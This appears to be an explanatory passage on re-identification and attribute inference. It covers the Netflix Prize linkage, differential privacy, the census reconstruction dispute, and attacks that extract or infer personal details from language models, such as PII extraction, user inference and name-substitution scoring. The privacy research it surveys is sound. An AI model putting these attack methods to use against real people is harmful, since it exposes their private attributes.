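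Unlike Sweeney's team in the Personal Genome Project study, Narayanan and Shmatikov had nobody to confirm either match, so they relied on the size of the gap. A gap of 28 standard deviations can't be converted directly into a probability of error, because the standard deviation describes how much the scores of all the records vary, and rare films can make a few scores very large without any true match.

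The remaining users offer an informal comparison. Even if all 50 users had been Netflix subscribers, only about six would have had a record in the release, so for most of them any match would have been false. Nearly all of the remaining users scored 2 or less, so eccentricities of 15 and 28 are very unlikely to be due to chance, and both matches are probably right. The comparison also suggests that the threshold of 1.5 would have been too low for real public ratings, since some of the false candidates may have passed it.

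Nobody knows how many of the 50 IMDb users could have been found, so the two matches don't give a success rate for the attack. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the test a proof of concept and warn that it shows nothing about the share of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

They also described what the private ratings revealed about one of the two users. In the earlier version they deduced the user's politics from strong opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky, guessed at religious views from ratings of two films about Jesus, and wondered whether a dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, implied something about the user's physical size. The published version leaves out the remark about size and warns against drawing conclusions from film preferences alone. They obtained the ratings through linkage but then inferred the user's politics and religion from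 them, and those inferences could be wrong even if the match was right.

Linking a subscriber to a Netflix record could do lasting damage even if the inferences drawn from that record were wrong. If the subscriber later opened an anonymous account elsewhere and discussed several of the same films, anyone with the Netflix file might trace that account to them.

### The cancelled second contest

In August 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, for which it planned to release subscribers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes and information about the films they had chosen. An attacker could have combined Sweeney's method with Narayanan and Shmatikov's. In December, four subscribers sued Netflix. Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach* reports that they included a lesbian mother from Ohio, who sued anonymously because she did not want her interest in gay-themed films made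 public. The plaintiffs relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law against disclosing people's video rentals, and asked the court to stop the new contest.

Netflix cancelled its planned second contest on 12 March 2010. Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) attributed the decision to the lawsuit, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had also been investigating. In a letter closing the investigation that day, the Commission's Mithal (2010) noted that Netflix had promised to give any future data only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The letter left open whether Netflix had broken the law.

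In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the idea of identifying people by a combination of facts to work on record linkage at least 60 years old. Companies had come to collect more data, so attackers no longer needed demographic facts. Researchers have since re-identified people from location data, card payments, browsing histories and writing style.

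### Five assumptions of record linkage

Sweeney's join and the Netflix algorithm use different facts and tolerate different amounts of error, but an attacker who relies on either makes the same five assumptions.

1. A true record of the target exists, or the attacker can detect its absence. Every row in the Netflix file came from a real subscriber's ratings. For people whom Netflix had left out, the attacker needed the eccentricity test to report that there was no match.

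2. The attacker's facts overlap with the record and come from somewhere else. An IMDb rating helps because the same person rated the same film separately on Netflix. If the attacker had copied the rating from the Netflix file, its agreement with the file would be no evidence of who the subscriber was.

3. The overlap singles the target out. Eight ratings with approximate dates nearly always did so, whereas two popular films without dates would fit thousands of subscribers.

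4. The attacker can notice a false match. Someone who knows the right answers can check directly, as the Personal Genome Project did. Without them, the attacker has to judge from how far the best candidate stands out from the others.

5. The attacker learns something from the record that the facts alone did not reveal. Narayanan and Shmatikov maintain that nobody could have deduced the IMDb user's private opinions from the public ratings, but they did not measure how well a guess would have done. The contest itself provides a rough baseline, since its whole purpose was to predict ratings from other ratings. The winning team's typical error, measured as a root mean square, was still about 0.86 stars after almost three years of work. The team also knew which films each subscriber had rated, which an attacker without the record would have had to guess as well.

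## Telling a leak from a statistical guess

An attacker can get a sensitive attribute right without learning it from anyone's data. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, imagine an attack that uses an anonymised file of professions to predict people's sex with 98 percent accuracy. If the targets are construction workers, and 98 percent of construction workers are men, the attacker could have matched that accuracy by answering "male" every time, without opening the file. The fifth assumption of record linkage, that the record reveals something the attacker's facts did not, fails here even though nearly every answer is right.

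Testing that assumption requires an imputation baseline, which measures how well an attacker could guess the attribute from the known facts and population statistics, without the record or model under test. Survey statisticians use imputation to fill in answers that respondents left blank. The simplest method gives everyone the most common value, and better ones use relationships between attributes, such as occupation and sex. A weak baseline can make a harmless release look dangerous. For example, the attack on construction workers is 48 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss but no more accurate than a guess based on occupation.

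This error has affected published results. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their attack appeared to improve precision by 22 percent over guesses based only on how common each marker was. They had also run the attack on patients whose data had not been used to train the model. Francis and Wagner point out that, compared with those results, the improvement was only 3 percent.

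### Harm to people outside the data

As with Ruth's salary, a published average can expose someone who never took part in the survey. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) makes the same point with the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose her exact height is a secret. An attacker who knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height once a statistical office publishes that average.

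The general proof that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard constructs such a fact for any useful release, so it doesn't depend on the attacker happening to know one. Suppose the secret is a single digit, 4, and a survey is about to publish a figure whose last digit nobody can predict. A helper who knows both the secret and the data adds the two digits, drops any tens and gives the attacker the result. If the figure ends in 7, the attacker receives a 1, because 4 + 7 = 11. The 1 is compatible with every possible secret, so it is useless until the figure is published. The attacker then knows the sum was 11 and subtracts 7 to get 4.

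Adding noise to the published figures does not solve the problem, because the helper can use an error-correcting code that lets the attacker recover the same key from any version of the figures accurate enough to be useful. Only a release from which readers learned nothing would be safe. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", though they concede that the attacker in their proof is "arguably contrived". The theorem shows that a publisher cannot promise to prevent every such disclosure regardless of what the attacker already knows, but it does not show that such disclosures are common.

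### What differential privacy bounds

Since Gross suffers the same harm whether or not she is in the database, Dwork proposed a promise about the difference that her participation makes. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra person, and let *K* be a procedure, partly random, that turns a dataset into a release. The procedure satisfies *ε*-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible releases,

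Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

The rule applies in both directions, because either dataset can be *D*₁. With *ε* = 0.1, one person's presence can make any release at most about 10.5 percent more likely, and with *ε* = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A publisher can meet this standard for a count, such as the number of people with diabetes, by adding random noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the noise averages about ten, which hides whether any particular person is included because one person changes the count by at most one. If the true count is 5,000, the published figure is still accurate enough for most purposes.

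The guarantee also covers any use of the release. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to insure Gross, her chance of getting cover hardly depends on whether she took part. Protection weakens for groups, because the factor for *c* people is e^(*cε*). Ten relatives who all take part in a survey with *ε* = 0.1 have, as a group, the same protection as one person with *ε* = 1.

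Differential privacy does not limit how much someone can learn about a population from a release, or how accurately they can then guess a member's attributes. A differentially private table of average heights could still reveal Gross's height, even if she had refused to take part.

### Dividing up a correct guess

Suppose 2 percent of a population have a certain diagnosis, and an attacker wants to know whether a woman called Ines has it. The attacker knows her age and a medicine she takes, and has access to a model trained on medical records.

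| What the attacker uses | Probability that Ines has the diagnosis | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| How common the diagnosis is | 2% | |
| The same, plus the facts about Ines | 10% | The attacker's own knowledge |
| The same, plus a model trained without her record | 12% | Patterns in other people's records |
| The same, plus a model trained with her record | 60% | Her own record |

The imputation baseline is 10 percent, which the attacker would have reached without the model. The developer is responsible for the rise to 12 percent, since the model reveals a pattern that the attacker did not know, but Ines could not have prevented that rise by withholding her record. Only the last 48 points come from her record, and a model that had memorised part of it could produce such a jump. Comparing 60 percent with 2 percent would attribute to the model ten points that do not come from her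 record, including eight that the attacker would have gained without the model.

Differential privacy limits only the last step. Replacing a record that contains the diagnosis with one that does not takes two changes, a removal and an addition, so Ines's diagnosis can shift the odds by at most a factor of e^(2*ε*). Suppose the attacker would infer from the model a 12 percent chance that she has the diagnosis, assuming her record was not used in training. If the developer trained the model with *ε* = 0.1, learning that her record was included could raise this to at most about 14 percent. With *ε* = 1 the limit is about 50 percent, which would allow most of the rise in the table.

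Measuring the last step requires two models. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers train two models with the same design and settings, one on private data and the other on separate data. If the first is consistently better at inferring the private attributes, the difference must come from the training data. The comparison must cover many people, because one model may do better on a single person by chance. They must also be independent of each other. If the diagnosis is hereditary and Ines's sister is in the training data, a model trained without Ines's record may still reveal something about her.

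A similar test works for released data. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) deals with synthetic data, which consists of artificial records made to resemble real ones. The attacker guesses a missing attribute from the most similar synthetic records, then repeats the guess with auxiliary records from the same population. If the synthetic records give more accurate guesses, they reveal more than the population's general pattern.

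Francis and Wagner calculate a stronger baseline from the original data with only the target removed. No real attacker has such data, but any method that beats this baseline must be drawing on the target's own record. They also measure recall, because an average over all targets can hide a serious leak that affects only a few of them, such as the two IMDb users whom Narayanan and Shmatikov matched. In Francis and Wagner's experiments, more than a quarter of the attacks were risky by their measure but safe by the older one.

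### How much a model adds to imputation

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attackers with and without access to a model. They trained a small neural network on the records of 50,000 Texas hospital patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures each patient had undergone. The attacker received 10,000 of these records with ethnicity removed and tried to identify the Hispanic patients, who made up about 28 percent. The attacker also had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of other patients from the same hospitals.

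Without access to the model, the attacker trains an imputation program on the complete records. With black-box access, the attacker can submit records to the model and see its answers. The attacker fills in "Hispanic" on each candidate's record and notes the model's confidence in the procedure the patient had. White-box access also exposes the model's internal workings, so the attacker can use the complete records to find the ten neurons whose activity is most closely associated with Hispanic ethnicity.

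Each attacker ranks the candidates and names the top 100. The table shows the precision of these lists. The attackers with a model combine its output with imputation.

| Attacker's access | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (imputation only) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 known records, the model makes no difference beyond the margin of error. The black-box score without imputation had a precision of 0.28, the same as picking patients at random. Other researchers' published attacks also did badly. In a second dataset, drawn from the US census, one attack guessed people's race correctly 6 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common race was right 78 percent of the time.

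The model helps most when the attacker knows little. Fifty records contain only about 14 Hispanic patients, too few to show how ethnicity relates to age, hospital charges or type of admission, and imputation from them did slightly worse than chance. The network had already learned such relationships from 50,000 records. The attacker needs the 50 known records only to find the neurons that reflect those relationships, which is easier than discovering the relationships themselves. An attacker with 5,000 records can learn them directly. The gap was even wider in the census data, where an attacker with 500 known records looked for Asian respondents, who made up 6 percent. Precision was 0.25 with imputation and 0.82 with the white-box attack alone.

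All of this gain seems to correspond to the step from 10 to 12 percent in Ines's case. Jayaraman and Evans found that patients were equally exposed whether or not the network had trained on their records. When they removed the 39 or so most exposed Hispanic patients and retrained the network, about 23 of them were still exposed. Training with differential privacy at *ε* = 1 did not help either. With 50 known records, the white-box attack alone still had a precision of 0.46, compared with 0.24 for imputation. The attack did not depend on any one patient's record, so this was not a failure of differential privacy.

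These results come from small networks trained on tables, so they do not rule out leaks of individual records from language models, which can memorise whole passages. But they changed how researchers test such attacks. *DeSIA* (2025) calls the problem "the imputation issue" and reports that recent studies measure an attacker's success with and without the model.

The comparison still depends on how good the attacker's other data are. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes practical imputation, which uses data an attacker might realistically have, from ideal imputation. When the attacker's data misrepresented certain groups, practical imputation did worse than attacks on the model in the groups most at risk. Ideal imputation did about as well as those attacks in two of the three groups tested. The study recommends using practical imputation to judge how much an attacker gains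 and ideal imputation to judge how much the model leaks. For Ines, the baseline would be 10 percent with practical imputation and about 12 percent with ideal imputation.

### Whether a statistical guess violates privacy

Researchers disagree about whether the step from 10 to 12 percent is a privacy problem. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue that it is not. The ten signatories, who include Dwork and Naor, were replying to a study of the US census by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the ordinary data from 2010, so Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

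Bun and colleagues compare the voter predictions with learning that a 40-year-old man smokes and concluding that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established the link between smoking and cancer before he was born, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. The voter predictions likewise describe a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and a voter who moved across the country might get a different prediction. If such inferences were breaches, all research on human populations would be a privacy attack.

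Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, had already argued the opposite with an experiment. He took a survey of 30,718 adults and counted, for example, how many people in each occupation were men or had a degree. He added noise to the counts to satisfy differential privacy, then used them to predict each person's occupation or marital status. For *ε* between 0.1 and 1, the noise changed each count by a few people to a few dozen, which was enough to hide any individual without obscuring the patterns.

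Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 13 percent of the time for occupation and 45 percent for marital status. The predictions from noisy counts were much more accurate. For about a quarter of the people, the program gave its answer on marital status a probability above 80 percent, and in some of the experiments predictions that confident were right about 85 percent of the time. When tested on people left out of the counts, the program was about as accurate as it was for those included.

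Cormode argues that this makes Dwork's example about Gross's height more worrying. An attacker is unlikely to know how Gross compares with the average Lithuanian woman, but can reasonably assume that her height depends on her age, sex and ethnicity in much the same way as other people's, and can then use the survey to estimate it. If an attacker guesses someone's secret with high confidence, it is little comfort to her that her own data played no part. If finding the pattern took a genetic study costing millions of dollars, most attackers could not have found it themselves, so by Dalenius's standard, publishing the study caused the disclosure.

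The two sides agree on what differential privacy guarantees and disagree mainly about whether a publisher is responsible for inferences it doesn't prevent. The smoking example is persuasive partly because everyone already knows about the link between smoking and cancer and benefits from knowing it. It is less persuasive if only the released model reveals the pattern and an insurer uses it to turn people away. Cormode accepts, though, that these patterns may be what the data are for.

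Jayaraman and Evans take a position between the two. They see no added risk if the attacker could have made the same inference from public statistics, but a real risk if those statistics are not public. They also point out that someone worried about a leak from her own record can withhold it, whereas only the developer can reduce what a model reveals about the population, for example by restricting access to the model. Studies should therefore report the two gains separately, which for Ines would be 2 points and 48 points.

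### The dispute over the 2010 US census

A population's pattern is harder to separate from a person's data when the population is very small. The US Census Bureau publishes tables for individual blocks, some of which have only a few residents. Suppose a block has 49 white residents and one Asian resident. An attacker who guesses that a named resident is white will usually be right, and the guess would be the same if that resident had never answered the census. But the count of one Asian resident comes entirely from that person's form and would be zero without it.

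Researchers at the Bureau, led by its chief scientist John Abowd, tested what an attacker could learn from such tables. They reconstructed individual records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that could have produced the published 2010 census tables. They then matched these records by block, sex and age with commercial data that contained names. In 2019 Abowd reported that the reconstruction was correct for 46 percent of the population and that 17 percent could be re-identified. *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, published by the Georgetown Center for Children and Families in 2026, puts the number who could be re-identified at more than 52 million. An attacker who had the Bureau's own names and addresses could re-identify about 180 million people, or 58 percent. According to the blog post *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation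 for using differential privacy* (2021), Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

The Bureau used differential privacy for its detailed tables from the 2020 census, but not for the state totals that determine seats in Congress. In the three previous censuses, it swapped records between similar households in nearby areas.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2021 that the experiment had no baseline, like a clinical trial without a control group, so many of the matches could have been due to chance. If there are 160 equally likely combinations of age and sex, for example, an invented person has a 47 percent chance of matching at least one real resident of a block of 100 people. Ruggles and Van Riper assigned attributes at random from national statistics and got about as many matches as the Bureau. Ruggles also doubted that anyone would use such an attack,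 because an investigator who found most of the reconstructed records wrong would give up.

Abowd's later figures on race and ethnicity had a similar weakness. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that everyone belonged to the largest racial or ethnic group in their block. This guess had better precision and recall than the Bureau's reconstruction. Francis called it a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can learn such things.

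*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd et al., 2023) then focuses on people outside their block's largest group, for whom Francis's guess is almost always wrong. The table shows the results for 2.1 million such people whom the commercial data placed in the correct block.

| Basis for naming a person's race and ethnicity | Guesses | Correct | Precision |
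|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records (two versions) | 1.5–1.6 million | 0.9–1.0 million | 60–65% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's smaller groups | 1.6 million | 0.3 million | 17% |
| Records protected by the 2020 method | 0.6 million | 0.1 million | 17% |

The gap between 60 and 17 percent is strong evidence of a leak, but it does not measure the leak exactly. The random guesses did not use a person's age or sex, which might have improved them. The 2020 method hides local patterns as well as individual records, so the fall in precision in the last row may partly reflect the loss of those patterns. Francis and Wagner note that the Bureau described a better test, repeating the attack with each target's data removed, but considered it too expensive to run.

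Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions could have produced the published tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. If so, the attacker cannot tell a true match from a false one, and the fourth assumption of record linkage fails. The 2023 study partly answers this objection, because it identified a group of nearly a million people, or 0.3 percent of the population, for whom the predictions of race and ethnicity were 95 percent correct. The original figures of 52 million and 180 million therefore greatly overstated what the attack had shown, but Ruggles and Van Riper's comparison does not rule out a serious leak for a small minority.

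On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned both swapping and differential privacy. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* quotes the order as stating that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product". The Bureau may now only withhold figures or make them less precise, for example by rounding them or merging areas. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, published by the data users' association APDU in August 2026, reports that even critics of the 2020 method worried about losing local data. The order had already indefinitely delayed one year's results from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey.

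Rounding without randomness cannot satisfy differential privacy. If the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest ten, a true count of 14 becomes 10 and a count of 15 becomes 20. An attacker who knows about the other 14 people can then tell with certainty whether the fifteenth is in the data.

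## What a language model's statement about a person is based on

Both classic attacks searched records that already existed. A language model generates its answer only when asked, and it can produce one about a person who appears nowhere in its training data. This puts the first two assumptions of record linkage in doubt. An attacker who asks about a named person does not know whether the model retains any information about that person, or whether an answer that matches facts the attacker already has is evidence of anything.

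### Four sources of an answer

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot about Agnieszka Torwid, an invented dentist in Gdańsk. The answer may come from memorised training text about her, such as a local newspaper interview. It may also come from regularities about similar people. Most people called Agnieszka are Polish women, so a model can get her sex and native language right without any text about her. The answer may also come from cues in the prompt. If the attacker mentions that the clinic's staff have email addresses of the form firstname.surname, the model can work out hers. If the chatbot can search the web, the answer may come from a document it retrieves, such as the clinic's staff page.

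Only the memorised text resembles a released record, because it comes from a real document about Torwid that the attacker may never have seen. An answer based on a regularity would be the same for a dentist who did not exist. An answer based on a cue repeats the attacker's own information, so its agreement with what the attacker knows is no better evidence than a rating copied from the Netflix file. A retrieved page is a real document, but the attacker could open it directly on the web. The danger with retrieval is that software can gather scattered pages about one person, the kind of aggregation that *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines.

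*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways in which a model without web access can arrive at a correct statement about a person: it may have memorised a specific record, inferred the attribute from context, combined indirect identifiers in the training data, or fallen back on what is common in the population. The paper concludes that nobody can tell these apart from the output alone. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorise, gives an example of combination. If one training document states that A is a student of B, and another that B is a professor at a certain university, a model can correctly answer that A studies at that university, although no document contains that fact.

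If a model reliably produces a person's full date of birth, the date was almost certainly in its training data, because a random guess has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. Sex, native language or a common illness is easier to guess, so the attacker needs a comparison to tell whether a correct answer came from training data about the person.

### Scoring each possible value

An attacker who knows Torwid's name, profession and city can use training-data attribute inference on her by having the model score a sentence about her with each of four conditions. The attacker then does the same with other names in place of hers. The probabilities below are invented, and each column adds up to 1.

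| Condition | Probability with her name | Average with other names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Asthma | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Epilepsy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.00 |

An attacker who picks the condition with the highest score will answer "migraine". But migraine scores about as high for any dentist in Gdańsk, so that answer gives no information specific to Torwid. Even a score of 0.95 would give none if the other names also scored 0.95. Epilepsy is the only condition that her name makes more likely, although it has the lowest score in the column.

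A ratio of four is a reason to suspect memorised text, but it does not establish that Torwid has epilepsy, and the model still gives that a probability of only 8 percent. If the attacker tries enough people and conditions, some ratios will be large by chance. The attacker therefore has to check how much the ratio varies across other names and whether it stays large when the wording changes.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, turned this comparison into a formula. Let *L* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a value, so that a likelier value has a lower *L*. The score of a value is

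[*L*(this person) − *L*(name)] − [*L*(this person) − *L*(similar names)],

where "this person" stands for a sentence with no name in it, and the last term is an average over altered spellings of the name. The two terms for "this person" cancel, which leaves *L*(similar names) − *L*(name). In effect, the score depends only on the comparison with similar names. (Staufer's general formula gives the second bracket an adjustable weight, but the study set it to 1.) If every replacement name gave epilepsy a probability of 0.02, its score would be ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39, and the scores of the other conditions would be slightly below zero.

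The measured effect of a name depends on what replaces it. The model might give "woman" a probability of 0.98 for Torwid and 0.50 for "this person", which looks like a large effect of her name. But if other Polish women's names replaced hers, the probability would still be about 0.98, and the effect would vanish. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the method of swapping names to a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that differed in racially suggestive names. It warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

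Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave each public figure they studied up to four kinds of control: a name with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single letter, and an unrelated name of the same region and gender. The single-letter variants were poor controls for famous people because 66 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model, still led the model to the celebrity. An attacker who used such a misspelling as the control could cancel out information the model had actually memorized about the person.

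Even with good controls, passing the name-replacement test shows only that the model's output links epilepsy to the name Agnieszka Torwid, and another person with that name may be the one who has it. Retraining the model without her record would be a stricter test, but an outsider cannot do that with a commercial model, so name replacement is usually the best comparison available.

### Three early designs

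In 2023 three groups of researchers published attacks that differ mainly in what the attacker knows beforehand. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Nils Lukas and colleagues distinguished extraction from two more targeted attacks, reconstruction and inference. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever personal details the model produces. In reconstruction, the attacker has a passage with a personal detail masked, such as a court report without the defendant's name, and uses the model to fill the gap. In what they call inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates and uses the model to choose among them.

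Reconstructing a masked name is close to re-identification, but it requires an unusually well-informed attacker, who already has most of the training document. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das et al., 2024) reports that one group's method extracted up to ten times as many personal details from GPT-2 models as an earlier attack. Training with record-level differential privacy greatly reduced the leakage but did not end it. One likely reason is that the same name or address can occur in several records, and the guarantee weakens with each one.

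ProPILE, a tool by Siwon Kim and colleagues, lets people test whether a model might reveal their personal details. To check her phone number, a user enters other details about herself, such as her name, email address and employer, and the tool measures how probable the number is as a continuation. If the probability is 0.1, the number will appear in one answer out of ten on average, and a stranger who asks the same question ten times has a 65 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A second mode, for developers with access to the model's internals, uses known examples to find the inputs that reveal the most personal details. Staufer points out that the evaluation covered only five kinds of detail (phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses, family relations and affiliations) and only OPT-1.3B, a fairly small model with 1.3 billion parameters.

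Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, addressed the first assumption of linkage. Their attacker has a few texts by a particular person and wants to know whether a developer fine-tuned a model on other writing of hers. For each text, the attacker divides its probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under a reference model that was not trained on her writing, takes the natural logarithm, and then averages the results. If three of her emails are 1.5, 2 and 3 times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the reference model, the average is 0.73. The attacker treats an average above a chosen threshold as evidence that her writing was in the fine-tuning data.

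The researchers fine-tuned models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on comments by Reddit users, articles from news sites and emails by Enron employees, leaving some authors out for comparison. The full collections covered 5,194 Reddit users, 2,839 sites and 136 employees. On some of the data, the attack almost perfectly distinguished authors whose texts were used in fine-tuning from those whose texts were not. When the researchers added a recurring feature to an author's texts, such as an email signature or a pet phrase, their measure of the attack's success rose by up to 40 percent.

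By itself, this attack reveals no attribute. Like the sighting of Ruth in the waiting room, it shows only that the person is present, which can be harmful if everybody in the data has the same rare disease. Kandpal and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified setting, the attack's expected score cannot exceed the person's share of the fine-tuning data multiplied by a measure of how unusual her writing is. The 136 employees each contribute an average of 0.7 percent of the emails. One person's share of a training set drawn from the whole web is tiny, so the attack should do far worse there unless her writing is extremely distinctive.

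### Removing the cues from the prompt

Researchers often took a correct address or phone number from a language model as proof that the model had memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, repeated such tests in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. Their measure was the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer, with some adjustments for email addresses and phone numbers. If the prompt includes a clinic's fax number and the answer is the clinic's ten-digit phone number, which differs only in the last digit, the overlap is 0.9.

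The models, called mGPT, were trained on a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check what was in it. When they gave the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the text that came just before an email address in the training data, it completed 527 addresses correctly, about 1 percent of those tested. It also completed 118 phone numbers correctly, or 0.23 percent. The average overlap was 0.90 for the correctly completed addresses and 0.50 for the others. When the overlap was below 0.5, the model completed almost no addresses correctly.

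The same model produced 172 correct email addresses when prompted with a person's name, sometimes with one further detail. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them little more than the name. The model also produced only three of the 172 when the researchers supplied the original preceding text. The 12 correct phone numbers were all Russian, and the digits of each were part of the email address in the prompt.

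Luo and colleagues also ran the test on people whose details were not in the training data, which serves the same purpose as replacing a name. With strong cues, the models reconstructed some of those details too, and the probability of the correct answer rose with the overlap similarly for both groups. A guessable address therefore gets a high score whether or not it was in the training data.

When asked only for a list of email addresses or phone numbers, the 13-billion-parameter model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers among many thousands of false ones. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". An attacker who obtained a real phone number would still not know whose it was. Eight methods for detecting whether a passage had been in the training data did little better than random guessing.

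The study probably understates memorisation somewhat. It excludes every answer that resembles the prompt, including addresses that a model memorised but that happen to contain the owner's name. The models were also small by current standards, and memorisation increases with size. Still, the results show that earlier counts of leaked addresses included many successful guesses.

### What a model produced about private individuals

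Those tests used names from a web archive. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 residents of the European Union instead checked statements about themselves from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Participants entered their full names, chose three of 50 attributes and judged the answers. They rated 45 percent of the model's top guesses as correct. The table shows how accuracy varied and how often participants believed that the information about them was online.

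| Attribute | Correct | Online, according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 38% | 33% |
| Residence | 29% | 58% |
| Academic degree | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 0% | 19% |

The model was most accurate on attributes that have few possible values or that a name suggests. About 62 percent of the participants were men, so always answering "male" would have been right about 62 percent of the time, and first names easily account for the rise to 94 percent. Always guessing "heterosexual" would probably have done about as well as the model did on orientation. Occupation is a more informative test. Of the 30 people who chose it, 25 said that their occupation was online, and the model got two right. The model gave no correct answers to the nine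 people who tried a medical condition or the four who tried a phone number.

Staufer and Morehouse see signs that the model did more than guess. Accuracy was 61 percent for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32 percent for the rest. However, the facts most often online included some that are easy to guess, such as gender, so there would be a gap even if the model had memorised nothing. Two other comparisons are better explained by guessing from names. Accuracy was 50 percent for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28 percent for people who thought it did not. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names than for those with common names, even though a model should confuse people with rare names with fewer namesakes.

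The model also often got blue eyes right, although most people in the world have brown ones, and Staufer and Morehouse argue that naive guessing would not explain this. A simpler explanation is that the test's prompts could reveal the answer. The tool gave GPT-4o sentences cut off after the first two letters of the last word and had it complete the word. Some of these letter pairs came from the participant's true answer, and 20 were random decoys. Every decoy pair contained a vowel, so a sentence about eye colour that ended in "bl" could only have come from someone who had entered a word such as "blue". The tool did adjust for what the model produced about an unnamed person, but its ranking gave more weight to how often an answer appeared.

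An attacker would not have those two letters, so the real figures for an attacker are likely to be lower. But the format tended to cut answers to one word, which disadvantaged longer answers such as job titles. Newer models may also retain more about people who seldom appear online.

### Why there may be no record to find

A row in a hospital database keeps one patient's details together and separate from everyone else's. Training a language model does not preserve this separation, because it adjusts the same parameters on every document. The model retains associations with a person's name, without dates or links to the pages they came from. In Staufer and Morehouse's tests, xAI's Grok-3 gave Paramount as the employer of the actress and director Ida Lupino, where the reference answer was Warner Bros. She had worked for both at different times, and a personnel file would have shown the order.

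Associations with one name may also come from several people. Staufer and colleagues warn that a model can give a celebrity's attributes to someone with the same or a similar name. Adding a city or a profession to the prompt may pick out the right person, but it also gives the model more information on which to base a stereotype. Each additional correct rating helped Narayanan and Shmatikov's attacker, but when Staufer and colleagues added up to four true facts about a person before the question, the models ranked the correct answer first less often. This was probably because the extra context made other answers plausible too. Staufer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which such facts helped.

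People who rarely appear in the training data leave weaker traces in the model. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For each of five attributes, including occupation and place of birth, the models ranked the true value against 100 false ones. Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B model ranked the true value first in 38.8 percent of cases for the well-known group and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known group. One model from the French company Mistral ranked no true value first for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Even these people were prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, unlike most private individuals.

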